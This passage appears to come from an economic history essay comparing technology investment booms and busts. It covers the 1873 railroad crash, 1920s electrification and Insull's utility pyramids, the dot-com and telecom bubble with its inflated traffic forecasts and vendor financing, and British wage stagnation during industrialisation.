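Cotter (2021), in *Off the Rails*, also finds that when a railroad defaulted on its bonds, local banks lost deposits, lent less and held more idle cash. Waves of bond defaults usually do limited harm on their own, but in 1873 the country also had a banking crisis. Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Corporate Default Crises*, compared default waves since 1866 with banking crises and found that the banking crises had much larger effects on the economy.

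Nobody collected national unemployment figures in the 1870s. Liberty Street Economics cites an estimate that 100,000 people in New York City, a quarter of its workers, had no job. That estimate is too rough to apply to the whole country, but the hardship was clearly severe. Tens of thousands of people, many of them former soldiers, took to the roads, and the word "tramp" came into common use.

### Vienna and the money supply

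The Vienna crash helps explain why bond prices fell in the summer of 1873, but the railroad slump had started before it. Builders laid 31 percent less track in the first three months of that year than in the same months of 1872. European investors may have become cautious before the crash, but the Northern Pacific had never managed to sell them many bonds, and its troubles began at least a year before the crash.

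Government monetary policy probably had more influence on what happened after the panic. During the Civil War the government had issued greenbacks, paper money that holders could not exchange for gold at a fixed rate. In 1874 Congress passed a bill to issue more, but President Ulysses Grant vetoed it because he feared inflation. In January 1875 Congress voted to retire some of the greenbacks and return to gold within four years. Reducing the supply of money tends to lower prices, and falling prices make debts harder to repay. If a railroad took in $100 a year and owed $70 in interest, a 20 percent fall in its rates would reduce the money left for running trains from $30 to $10, unless traffic grew.

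Many historians have blamed this policy for prolonging the depression. How well the charge holds up depends on when the depression ended.

### Five years or two

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which keeps the standard record of American recessions, dates this one from October 1873 to March 1879. At 65 months, it is the longest in the record. The NBER's annual dates for this period are based largely on a 1926 book by Willard Thorp that summarises newspaper and trade press reports on business conditions for each year.

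In *An Improved Annual Chronology of U.S. Business Cycles since the 1790's*, Davis (2005) dated recessions using an index of physical output instead of written descriptions of business conditions. The index combines 43 manufacturing and mining series, measured in units such as tons and yards, and contains no prices. Davis dates a recession from the last year before output fell to the last year of the decline. By this rule, the contraction of the 1870s ran from 1873 to 1875, three years shorter than in the NBER's annual dates.

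Davis suggests two reasons for the difference. Newspapers printed the prices of cotton, flour and iron but rarely the quantities sold, so years of falling prices looked like years of falling production. Reporters were also quick to notice a downturn but often kept describing business as weak after it had begun to recover. Across the century, Davis dates the end of 8 of the 21 recessions in both chronologies earlier than the NBER does, and none later.

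Other evidence also supports a shorter recession. According to a history of American recessions from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, even the output estimates used to date the longer recession show no fall in real national product, and growth sped up after 1875. Davis's dates are not final, though. In *A revision of the US business-cycles chronology 1790-1928*, Darné, Charles and Diebolt (2014) used GDP estimates and changed more than half of the turning points in the earlier chronologies.

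Davis's evidence on industrial output is better than Thorp's, but his index leaves out construction. By his rule, a recession ends when output stops falling, even if factories are still far from busy. Railroad building stayed below 3,000 miles a year until 1879, and the debts of failed businesses, which had nearly doubled in 1873, remained high through 1878. Mill work might therefore have been easier to find in 1876 than work laying track.

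If Davis is right, the decision to return to gold came in the year industrial output reached its lowest point, and output grew while the policy was in force. The policy could still have hurt debtors, including the railroads, for years, but it would be a less convincing explanation for lost industrial production.

### Who lost, and what happened to the lines

Most bankrupt railroads kept running. A court appointed a receiver to manage the line while its creditors negotiated, although Cotter finds that receivers lacked the legal powers to maintain full operations. In a typical reorganisation, bondholders accepted lower interest or exchanged their bonds for shares, which reduced the company's fixed payments.

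The Northern Pacific's bondholders exchanged their bonds for preference shares in 1875. Those who kept the shares owned part of a railroad that reached the Pacific in 1883, while those who sold before then took a loss. Smithsonian Magazine describes the bondholders and Cooke's depositors as wiped out, which is too strong for the bondholders who kept their shares. Depositors at the New York Clearing House banks did much better. One member bank failed in the panic, and its creditors eventually got all their money back.

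European investors also paid for part of the network. The Saint Paul and Pacific, a Minnesota line that went bankrupt, had sold most of its bonds in the Netherlands. The Dutch holders sold them at a large discount to James J. Hill and his partners, who used the railroad to build the Great Northern.

Railroad building passed its 1871 peak in 1881, when companies added 9,846 miles. Even with the slump, nearly half of the 85,000 miles that the Census Bureau counted at the end of 1879 had been built in the 1870s. Railroads went on borrowing heavily, and in the panic of 1893 the Northern Pacific went bankrupt again, along with most of the other big western lines, though the Great Northern survived.

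## Electricity and the boom of the 1920s

Thomas Edison's first American power station began supplying lower Manhattan in September 1882. *From Insull to Enron* (Cudahy and Henderson, 2005) describes the cycle that drove the industry's growth. Larger stations produced power more cheaply, lower prices attracted new uses, and the added revenue paid for still larger stations. But electricity did little to raise productivity in American factories until the 1920s. By then investors were buying shares in power companies that had borrowed heavily, and the decade ended with the start of the Great Depression.

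### One engine, then many motors

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David explained the delay. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. As History News Network summarises the argument, owners built these factories on several floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. The shafts had to keep turning even when only a few machines were in use.

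Factory owners who switched to electricity usually began by replacing the steam engine with a large motor. They kept the shafts, belts and building, so they saved some fuel, but work moved through the factory as before. Many others kept their steam engines, which still had years of service left.

The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, so managers could arrange them in the order of the work, often on a single floor. Managers could also stop one department while the others kept running. But the new layout usually required a new building and people who knew how to design and run it.

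Learning to use a new technology can lower productivity at first, as the newsletter Faster, Please! notes in a summary of David's work. If a factory moves 5 of its 100 production workers to planning a new layout, output per worker drops by about 5 percent until the layout is ready.

Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, just over half in 1919 and more than three-quarters in 1929. Manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to the labour and capital used, grew by about 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929, after hardly growing in the previous decade. David calculated that the spread of small motors could account for about half of this acceleration. He compared industries, so his estimate may include some gains from assembly lines and better management, which often arrived in the same new buildings as the motors.

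In *Computer and Dynamo*, David called electricity and the computer "general purpose engines". Economists now call such inventions general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, but only after changing how they work. Some sceptics replied that electrification and computers have little in common, and David defended the comparison with further evidence in a later paper.

### Companies that owned companies

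American generating capacity almost doubled between 1922 and 1930, from 22 million to 43 million kilowatts. Local power companies were often too small to raise the money for this themselves. Holding companies, which own controlling stakes in other companies, could borrow more cheaply and share engineers among many towns. Kent (1993), in *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935*, reports that by 1924 their groups produced 74.6 percent of the country's electricity. Nineteen holding companies controlled 90 percent of operating companies by 1930.

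A holding company could belong to another holding company, and each might sell its own bonds and preference shares. Suppose an operating company earns 100 a year from its power stations and owes 60 in interest and preference dividends. The remaining 40 goes to a middle company, which owns all the operating company's ordinary shares and owes 24 to its own lenders and preference shareholders. That leaves 16 for the top company, which owes 10 and keeps 6 for its shareholders. The table shows what each company has left when the power stations earn more or less than 100.

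| Operating profit | 106 | 100 | 94 | 88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left in the operating company after paying 60 | 46 | 40 | 34 | 28 |
| Left in the middle company after paying 24 | 22 | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| Left in the top company after paying 10 | 12 | 6 | 0 | −6 |

A 6 percent rise in operating profit doubles the income of the top company's shareholders, and a 6 percent fall wipes it out. If profit falls by 12 percent, the top company can't meet its fixed payments, although the operating company can still easily meet its own. A 6 percent fall in revenue is enough to reduce profit by 12 percent if the operating company has revenue of 200 and running costs of 100 that it cannot cut. Electricity revenue fell by about 6 percent in the Depression, while manufacturers' revenue fell by 63 percent.

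Some groups were weaker than their accounts suggested. Robert Healy, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, told Harvard alumni that companies commonly raised the value of their property in their own books or sold it to a related company at a higher price. Healy (1939) cited a government investigation of 91 operating companies, which found that such changes had added 22 percent to the recorded value of their assets. Some groups had as many as eight holding companies between the power stations and the company at the top.

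These holding company structures may still have been worth having. Mahoney (2012) found in *The Public Utility Pyramids* that shares in both the top companies and their subsidiaries fell when Congress moved closer to banning the structures in 1935. If holding companies had mainly been taking value from their subsidiaries, the subsidiaries' shares should have risen.

### The collapse of Samuel Insull's group

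Samuel Insull, who came from England to work as Edison's secretary, built one of the largest power groups in the United States from Chicago. By one estimate, he controlled more than half a billion dollars of investment while owning less than $30 million of it.

In 1928 Insull learned that Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland financier, was buying large blocks of shares in his companies. To keep control, Insull created two new companies at the top of the group, Insull Utility Investments and Corporation Securities, which bought shares in the rest and in each other. They paid for the shares partly by selling bonds and preference shares to the public. In 1929 an auditor objected that the group was overstating its profits by counting dividends paid in shares at their market price, but Insull persuaded the auditor to give way.

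After the stock market crashed in October 1929, President Herbert Hoover asked business leaders to keep investing. Insull promised $200 million of new construction and had to borrow much of the money. In 1930 he also agreed to buy Eaton's shares for $56 million. Chicago's banks could not lend the whole sum, so he borrowed $20 million in New York and offered shares in the two top companies as security.

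When Britain left the gold standard in September 1931, American share prices fell sharply. Insull had to pledge more and more shares as collateral, until the two top companies had pledged everything they owned. The banks brought in the accountants Arthur Andersen, who spread the cost of each machine evenly over its life, whereas Insull had set money aside in a reserve for replacements. Under the new method, his main holding company, Middle West Utilities, was insolvent. Insull resigned from his posts in June 1932.

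Insull's group had made every dividend and interest payment until late 1931. Falling profits destroy the top company in the worked example, but Insull's group was brought down first by the fall in the shares securing his loans. Cudahy and Henderson write that the collapse wiped out 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders, but they also cite a calculation that the public eventually lost 24.1 percent of the $2.6 billion it had invested. Almost all the losses fell on investors in the holding companies and investment trusts. Juries acquitted Insull of fraud and embezzlement, and a judge threw out a third case.

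According to the SEC Historical Society, 53 utility holding companies with $1.7 billion of securities went into receivership or bankruptcy after the crash.

### Profits, pay and top incomes

According to the most quoted figures, factory output per hour rose by 32 percent between 1923 and 1929, hourly wages by 8 percent and company profits by more than 60 percent. Consumer prices hardly changed, so workers were better off, but their pay rose much more slowly than their output, as had also happened during British industrialisation. Factories employed about 10.7 million people in both 1919 and 1929, although they made far more goods in 1929.

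Measuring from 1923 makes the gap look larger because hourly factory pay, adjusted for prices, had risen by about a tenth in the previous four years. The figures also leave out farmers, whose incomes were depressed for most of the decade, and service workers.

Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez estimated in *Income Inequality in the United States* (2003) that the richest 1 percent received 14.5 percent of income in 1920 and 19.6 percent in 1928, excluding gains on shares. Including those gains, the 1928 figure is about 24 percent. The estimates come from tax returns, and Congress cut the top tax rate from 73 to 25 percent during the decade, which gave rich people less reason to hide income or hold tax-free bonds. The economic historian Gene Smiley has argued that the tax cuts explain much of the increase. The share was also unusually low in 1920. It had been 17.6 percent in 1917, so it rose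 only two points between then and 1928.

Some income probably shifted towards profits and the rich in the 1920s, but less than the most extreme comparisons suggest. The estimates can't show how much of the shift was due to electricity. Households also borrowed to buy cars and appliances, and consumer debt rose from about 4.5 percent of personal income in 1918–20 to more than 9 percent in 1929. This borrowing let spending grow faster than pay.

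### Did the technology boom cause the slump?

The order of events fits the BIS's account, in which the electrification boom led to a recession, but electricity is not an obvious cause. Power sales held up far better than sales of most other things, and Insull expanded his building plans after the crash. Housing better fits the pattern of an investment bust, but spending on buildings had already fallen 6 percent from its 1925 peak by 1927, two years before the Depression began.

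Eichengreen and Mitchener (2003), in *The Great Depression as a Credit Boom Gone Wrong*, blame the combination of new technology and easy credit. Investors could buy shares with a 10 percent down payment and borrow the rest. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $1.50 in 1921 to $549 in 1929, which was 73 times earnings, although the company had never paid a dividend. Radio later became profitable, but advertisers first needed a large audience, and fewer than a third as many households owned a set in 1928 as in 1939.

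To test the idea, Eichengreen and Mitchener measured the boom in 16 countries by averaging how far three indicators were from their trends in 1928: the money supply relative to GDP, investment relative to GDP, and share prices. Countries with bigger booms had deeper slumps between 1929 and 1932, but the size of the boom explained less than a third of the differences. Of the three indicators, only share prices were strongly related to the slump on their own. Credit did the most harm where it accompanied a stock market boom and the least where it accompanied investment in buildings and equipment. Spending on power stations and factories therefore looks less dangerous than borrowing to buy shares in them.

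The rival explanation is that the Federal Reserve turned a recession into a depression. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963) that the Fed let thousands of banks fail while the money supply shrank by about a third. The economist Michael Bordo (2017) also blames the Fed, along with the gold standard, which committed countries to exchanging their currencies for gold at a fixed rate. He doubts that a credit boom caused the collapse.

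American output fell much further than Eichengreen and Mitchener's measure of the boom would predict. They attribute this to the banking crisis and to the Federal Reserve's decision to raise interest rates in 1931 to protect the dollar. Canada complicates this monetary explanation because it also had a stock market boom and then a severe slump, but all 11 of its commercial banks stayed open. Bank failures could have made the American slump worse without being necessary for a depression, and Canada also suffered from the American collapse and from drought.

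Eichengreen and Mitchener acknowledge that their measure can't cleanly separate a credit boom from other explanations, and they offer the credit boom as a supplement to the others. That seems right. New technology gave investors a reason for optimism and credit let them act on it, but the depth of the Depression depended more on what banks and governments did after 1929.

Nicholas (2008), in *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?*, tested whether the 1929 crash showed that investors had been wrong about new inventions. He used companies' patents to estimate how much of their share price reflected their technology between 1910 and 1939. Innovation was an important cause of the rise in prices in the late 1920s. In the crash, the value investors placed on technology did not fall significantly more than the value they placed on factories and machines. It probably would have if they had suddenly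 lost faith in the inventions.

His result does not rule out that the whole market was overpriced. Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022), in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, studied more than a million patents and found that during bubbles an invention raises its owner's share price by 40 percent more than later results justify.

### Power stations, factories and inventors after the crash

The power stations and lines kept working under new owners or under the old companies with less debt. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which remained in force until 2005, broke up the sprawling groups. More than 40 percent of the companies studied in *Organizational Form and Firm Performance* (Pérez-González, 2015) became independent.

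Factories also kept improving. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003), Alexander Field argued that this decade was the 1930s. He estimated that productivity outside farming grew by about 2.3 percent a year between 1929 and 1941, compared with 2.0 percent in the 1920s. Productivity growth in manufacturing slowed to about 2.6 percent a year, roughly half its earlier pace, but transport and distribution did better. Measuring to 1941 somewhat overstates the decade's growth, because by then the country was preparing for war and factories were busy again. For most of the period, millions of people did not share in these gains, and about a quarter of the workforce was unemployed in 1933.

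Independent inventors filed fewer patents in the places the Depression hit hardest, according to Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Crisis Innovation* (2020). But the patents they did file were better on average, so later inventors cited the work from those places as often as before. Some of the inventors moved to established firms. Those firms built up valuable patents during the recovery, but Nicholas found that for most of the 1930s shares in high-technology companies returned no more than shares in their competitors.

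## The dot-com and telecom boom of 1995 to 2002

In the late 1990s, American investors bought shares in dot-coms, young companies that did business through websites, and shares and bonds in telecom companies, which laid the cables that carried internet traffic. Dot-coms had few assets and little debt, so when they failed, their shareholders took most of the losses. Telecom companies built networks across continents, largely with borrowed money, so their failures also hurt lenders and equipment makers.

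Most of the new technology companies listed their shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange. Its main index began 1995 at about 750, rose 86 percent in 1999 and peaked at 5,049 on 10 March 2000. By 9 October 2002 it had fallen 78 percent, to 1,114, roughly its level in 1996.

The telecom boom was less famous but involved far more construction. The most quoted figures come from *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* (2004), by the economist Mark Doms. He found that listed telecom companies raised capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. Spending fell by 25 percent in 2001, to about $91 billion, and then to $49 billion in 2002. The peak was about 1.2 percent of American GDP, half the share that Furman gives for data centres in 2026.

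### Twenty carriers in Chicago

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let new companies compete with the local telephone monopolies. Other new companies built long-distance networks of optical fibre, thin glass strands that carry data as pulses of light. The United States had four nationwide fibre networks in 1990 and ten in 2000. Fibre routes grew from 143,000 miles in 1996 to 320,000 in 2000. In both Chicago and Minneapolis, the number of long-distance carriers rose from about five in 1990 to twenty.

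Each company had sensible reasons to build a lot. A network that reaches twenty cities is worth more than two that reach ten each, so starting small made little sense. Every company also hoped to finish before its rivals. And because digging a trench costs much more than the fiber that goes into it, companies laid far more fiber than they needed at first.

TeleGeography estimated that only 2.7 percent of installed fibre was in use by 2002, according to Dreazen's *Wall Street Journal* article *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*. Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* reports an earlier Merrill Lynch estimate that 3 percent of available capacity was in use. These figures overstate the waste, since spare strands were cheap and companies had expected to leave many unused for years. The expensive mistake was digging so many trenches along the same routes.

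### The hundred-day claim

Builders justified the new capacity by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers brought the public online.

In 2010, Odlyzko, the mathematician who also studied the railway mania, traced the claim's origins. The Commerce Department published it in April 1998 and attributed it to UUNet, a subsidiary of the telecom company WorldCom. UUNet ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance lines that connect smaller networks. The department's source was a white paper by the software company Inktomi that cited UUNet's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. Stock analysts and journalists then repeated the figure.

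It was already out of date. Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, who both worked at AT&T, estimated in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998) that traffic was growing by about 100 percent a year. The table uses their later estimates from *Growth of the Internet* (2001). The last column shows what traffic would have been if it had doubled every hundred days from the end of 1996.

| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days |
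|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16 | |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

The 1994 figure is precise because the government funded the main backbone and measured its traffic. Private companies ran the later backbones and mostly kept their figures secret, so the estimates for those years are rough. But even the highest estimate for 2000 was about a thousand times too low to support the claim.

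Simple arithmetic could also have exposed the error. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that if traffic had doubled every three months since 1994, every internet user would have been moving about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, by the end of 2000. Most people used modems that carried at most 28,000 bits per second, typically for less than an hour a day.

Many people also believed that users would quickly fill any new capacity. But when the British academic network doubled its transatlantic capacity in May 1998, its traffic from the United States grew by less than a third.

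### Why nobody corrected it

WorldCom later said that the figure had described the capacity of UUNet's own network. Jessica Yu (2010), who had worked at UUNet, remembered it as a measure of the company's traffic over a limited period and thought it unfair to assume that anyone had deliberately misled the public. Either account could explain how the claim began, but not why UUNet's chief operating officer told the *Washington Post* in September 2000 that internet usage had doubled every three months for the past five years.

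Odlyzko asked network engineers what they had believed at the time. Those at small or new firms had often taken the claim seriously, since their own traffic was sometimes growing that fast. Veterans at large networks had known by the late 1990s that it was false. Some kept quiet out of loyalty to colleagues, and others found that the claim helped them win bigger budgets. At Genuity, another large carrier, senior managers decided not to publish the company's slower growth because outsiders might conclude it was losing customers to rivals.

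At the end of 2000, Odlyzko met managers of AT&T's internet service, who had been telling customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold a year. If the tenfold figure had been right, AT&T would have been losing more than half its market share every year, but since total traffic was only doubling, its share was doubling too. He persuaded the managers of this, but many seemed disappointed, because a shrinking market share had been a good argument for getting more money from head office.

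In late 2000, James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, was still using the claim to argue that fibre supply could not meet demand. Investors had made the same mistake in the 1840s, when they accepted traffic forecasts that published figures contradicted.

### Five hundred times the capacity

In the slides for *What caused the telecom crash*, Odlyzko calculated that the potential capacity of American long-distance fibre grew about 500-fold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Companies had increased the miles of fibre fivefold, and new equipment that sent many colours of light down one strand had raised each strand's capacity about a hundredfold. Demand grew only about fourfold over the same period.

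The public internet was still a small part of long-distance traffic in 1997. The table applies Coffman and Odlyzko's estimated growth rates to the bandwidth that each kind of traffic used that year.

| Use of long-distance networks | Bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth a year | Bandwidth four years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Companies' private data lines | 45 | 40% | 173 |
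| Public internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

If the internet's share had instead doubled every hundred days, total demand would have grown almost 2,500-fold. A company that expected such growth could have thought a 500-fold increase in capacity was too small.

### Lending to your own customers

New telecom companies needed equipment before they had any revenue, and manufacturers competed for their orders by lending them the money to pay, a practice known as vendor financing. Peterson's *Euromoney* article *Vendor finance* ranks these manufacturers among the biggest and most reckless lenders of the boom. Lucent was the most aggressive, according to Tech Monitor. AT&T had spun it off in 1996, and by 1999 it was the largest telecom equipment company in the world.

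Suppose a manufacturer spends 60 making equipment and sells it for 100 to a start-up, which borrows the whole price from the manufacturer. The manufacturer can report 100 of revenue and a profit of 40, although it has spent 60 and received nothing. If the start-up fails and the manufacturer recovers 10 of the loan, it has lost 50 on the sale. The table excludes interest.

| | Customer pays cash | Customer borrows and repays | Customer borrows and fails |
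|---|---|---|---|
| Profit reported at the time of sale | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Cash gained or lost at the time of sale | +40 | −60 | −60 |
| Cash received later | 0 | +100 | +10 |
| Final gain or loss | +40 | +40 | −50 |

All three sales look equally profitable at first. Investors could not easily tell them apart because manufacturers reported the loans differently. Some counted them as current revenue, while others placed them in a separate finance division, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. The customers were also risky, since those with good credit could borrow elsewhere. In 1998, Leslie Rogers, who ran Lucent's customer financing in North America, complained that the sales staff had been shocked to hear that "loans are not investments without repayment expectations", RCR Wireless reported.

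Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, which provided wireless internet connections to businesses. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 and sued Lucent for $10 billion, claiming that Lucent had broken the agreement and caused the failure. Lucent denied this. In 2009 a federal appeals court upheld an order for Lucent to return $188 million that it had collected from Winstar a few months before the bankruptcy.

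When the boom ended, manufacturers that had lent customers money to buy their equipment, a practice called vendor financing, lost both orders and loan repayments from the same customers. *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies* (Lazonick and March) reports that Lucent's revenue fell from $38.3 billion in 1999 to $8.8 billion in 2006, and its workforce from 153,000 to 29,800. Lucent had also spun off two large divisions, so the bust explains only part of the drop. AI firms now use similar deals, known as circular financing.

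### Falling prices and fixed debts

Bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65 percent in each of the two years before September 2002, according to Dreazen. A price of $100 would have dropped to about $12. If a carrier's traffic quadrupled over those two years, its revenue would still have about halved, while the interest on its debts would have stayed the same.

Twenty-three telecom companies went bankrupt, according to the World Bank's *Boom, bang, bust in technology investments*. WorldCom, which had falsified its accounts, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, the largest in American history at the time. The industry had built up more than $1 trillion of debt worldwide, and its shares lost $4 trillion in value, according to Noam (2006).

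### How much of the boom was a mistake?

Information technology (IT) investment, here meaning business spending on computers, software and communications equipment, reached $402 billion in 2000. The table shows how it changed, using investment figures from Doms and GDP figures from McCarthy's *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us* (2004). All changes are measured from the end of one year to the end of the next.

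| Change during the year | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT investment, in dollars | +15.3% | +16.0% | −16.6% | +0.2% |
| Communications equipment only, in dollars | +11.0% | +28.6% | −21.1% | −9.8% |
| GDP, adjusted for prices | +4.3% | +2.3% | +0.1% | +2.9% |

Doms argues that falling prices explain most of the boom. Firms consider what equipment costs to use for a year, which economists call its user cost. Ignoring tax, the formula is

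user cost = price × (interest rate + depreciation − price change).

If a computer costs $1,000, interest is 5 percent, depreciation is 10 percent and computer prices are falling by 20 percent a year, using it for a year costs $350. A year later, a new computer of the same quality costs $800, and using it for a year costs $280. Firms therefore buy more computers, even if they don't expect each one to produce more than before.

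Using this approach, the Federal Reserve's model predicted that IT investment, adjusted for prices, would grow by 24.4 percent a year from 1994 to 1998, close to the actual 25.2 percent. The model did worse after that. It predicted growth of 14.7 percent in 1999, when investment grew by 20.5 percent, and growth of 7.9 percent in 2001, when investment fell by 7.8 percent.

Telecom companies explain much of this gap. Doms estimates that they accounted for more than two-thirds of the fall in IT spending in 2001, while dot-coms accounted for only about 7 to 13 percent of the fall between 2000 and 2002. His telecom estimate assumes that these companies cut capital spending by 20 percent in 2001. The Census Bureau recorded a fall of only 7 percent, which would reduce their share to about a quarter. Doms believes the Census figure is too low, given the many bankruptcies and the collapse in equipment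 makers' sales. In McCarthy's figures, communications equipment accounted for almost half of the fall in equipment and software investment in 2001, which also suggests a large telecom effect.

Telephone companies' investment in equipment reached about 33 percent of their existing stock in 2000, the highest rate since 1948 and up from an average of 18 percent before the boom. McCarthy also calculated that their profits would have had to grow by 8.7 to 10.1 percent a year to justify that spending, compared with the earlier 3.5 percent.

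Doms and McCarthy disagree about whether firms outside telecoms also invested too much. Doms notes that productivity kept growing quickly, which would be surprising if firms had wasted much of their spending. McCarthy finds that across 54 industries, those that had invested most heavily in the late 1990s tended to cut back most in 2001, which suggests that excessive optimism was not limited to telecoms. Doms's argument seems stronger for computers and software, which firms kept buying and using. But productivity could grow quickly across the whole economy even if some industries wasted a lot, and McCarthy acknowledges that firms may have lowered their forecasts because of the recession.

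### A short recession and a long wait for jobs

According to the NBER, the recession lasted only eight months, from March to November 2001. GDP hardly fell, although a drop in spending on equipment and software took 0.8 percentage points off growth in 2001. That spending had added 0.9 points in 1999. The terrorist attacks of 11 September also hurt the economy, especially airlines and tourism, but investment had been falling since the second half of 2000.

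Jobs took much longer to recover. Employers kept cutting jobs until August 2003, when there were about 2.7 million fewer than at the start of the recession, and employment did not return to its earlier level until 2005. Unemployment rose from about 4 percent in 2000 to 6.3 percent in June 2003.

Fast productivity growth made the wait longer. According to Doms, output per hour grew by more than 4 percent a year between the end of 2000 and the end of 2003. If output per hour grows by 4 percent and total output grows by 2.9 percent, as it did in 2002, firms need about 1 percent fewer hours of work. Some of the productivity growth probably came from the technology firms had bought during the boom, and some from managers making the remaining staff work harder. Many factory workers also lost their jobs to competition from imports. Investment fell suddenly by the two-year standard, but the damage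 to employment lasted well beyond two years.

### Why output fell so little

The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate eleven times in 2001, from 6.5 to 1.75 percent, and lowered it to 1 percent in June 2003. In May 2001 Congress passed a large tax cut, which President George W. Bush had proposed before the recession. That summer the Treasury sent households cheques of up to $600, worth about $38 billion in total, or almost 0.4 percent of GDP.

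Housing responded strongly to the lower interest rates. The average rate on a 30-year mortgage fell from about 8 percent in 2000 to under 6 percent in 2003, and builders started 1.85 million homes in 2003, up from 1.57 million in 2000. Many homeowners refinanced at lower rates and had more money to spend. When the stock market crashed in 1929, housing construction had already been falling for years, so it could not make up for lower investment elsewhere.

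Companies on the Nasdaq lost roughly $5 trillion of market value. If American households had owned all of those shares and cut their annual spending by 3.2 cents for each dollar lost, as Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimate, they would have spent $160 billion less a year, about 1.5 percent of GDP. The actual effect was probably smaller because foreigners owned some of the shares, although falls in other share prices also reduced spending. Cheap mortgages and rising house prices offset much of the effect.

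Who held the losses also mattered. People who owned dot-com shares became poorer, but few had borrowed so much that their lenders failed too. Insurers, pension funds, mutual funds and banks in many countries shared the losses on telecom debt. Only 4 American banks failed in 2001 and 11 in 2002, compared with thousands in the early 1930s. Foreign suppliers absorbed part of the fall in orders. Taiwan and Singapore, which exported a lot of electronics, both had recessions in 2001.

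Some economists blame the low interest rates used in the rescue for feeding the housing boom that ended in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Others put more weight on careless mortgage lending and money from abroad.

### Cheap bandwidth and faster productivity

The price of a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 calls at once fell from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million within about two years, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Most bankrupt networks kept running, and some shed their old debts in bankruptcy, which let them charge even less. Internet companies that survived the crash or started after it could therefore move data very cheaply.

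Output per hour grew 3.1 percent a year from 1995 to 2003, up from 1.4 percent a year between 1973 and 1995. Doms cites research suggesting that part of the later gain came from technology that firms had bought years earlier and needed time to learn to use, as factory owners had with electric motors. IT investment also recovered, rising 15.5 percent in 2003. Productivity growth slowed again after about 2004.

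Level 3 spent about $110 million a week on its network at the height of the boom, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025), and its shares later lost 95 percent of their value. Much of the industry's spare fibre sat unused for over a decade, until video streaming and other services came to use much of it in the early 2010s. The Nasdaq index did not pass its March 2000 peak until April 2015.

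## British industrialisation, when wages lagged behind output

The booms described so far ended in losses for investors. During Britain's Industrial Revolution, from about the 1760s to the 1830s, manufacturers began replacing hand work with machines, and the owners of capital prospered for decades while pay hardly rose. Friedrich Engels described the workers' poverty in *The Condition of the Working Class in England in 1844*. In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen named the period after him and estimated that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

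| Growth a year | 1760–1800 | 1800–1830 | 1830–1860 | 1860–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 0.26% | 0.63% | 1.12% | 1.03% |
| Real wages | 0.39% | 0.00% | 0.86% | 1.61% |

The annual return on capital rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to 15 percent in the early nineteenth and more than 20 percent by mid-century, when it stopped rising. Profits grew from about a fifth of national income to more than two-fifths. Allen calculated profits by subtracting wages and land rents from GDP, so they include house rents and the returns from running a small business, as well as any errors in the other figures.

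### Why wages waited for capital

A hypothetical town has 100 workers and just enough looms, workshops and houses for them. An invention then lets 80 workers produce what 100 did with the same equipment. The other 20 can't add to output until someone builds more, so they compete for the existing jobs. This holds down everyone's pay, and the owners of the equipment collect the gain. Once the town has a quarter more equipment, all 100 can work again and employers have to compete for them.

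Allen's model is less rigid, but he estimates that a 10 percent rise in the cost of labour relative to capital in 1810 would have led employers to use only about 2 percent more capital per worker. Most industries had no machine that could do the work. Much investment also went into housing and streets, which each new town worker needed regardless of wages.

Property owners paid for new equipment, since household budgets show that workers on average saved nothing. Allen estimates that capitalists saved about 20 percent of their profits and landowners about 14 percent of their rents. At those rates, the shift of income he finds between 1800 and 1840 would have raised saving from 7.6 to 9.3 percent of national income. The capital stock therefore responded slowly to higher profits.

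*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) gives growth rates for workers and capital that allow a rough check. If better technology lets each worker produce 1.3 percent more a year, and the number of workers also grows by 1.3 percent, capital has to grow by about 2.6 percent to keep up.

| Growth a year | 1770–1800 | 1800–1830 | 1830–1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of workers | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
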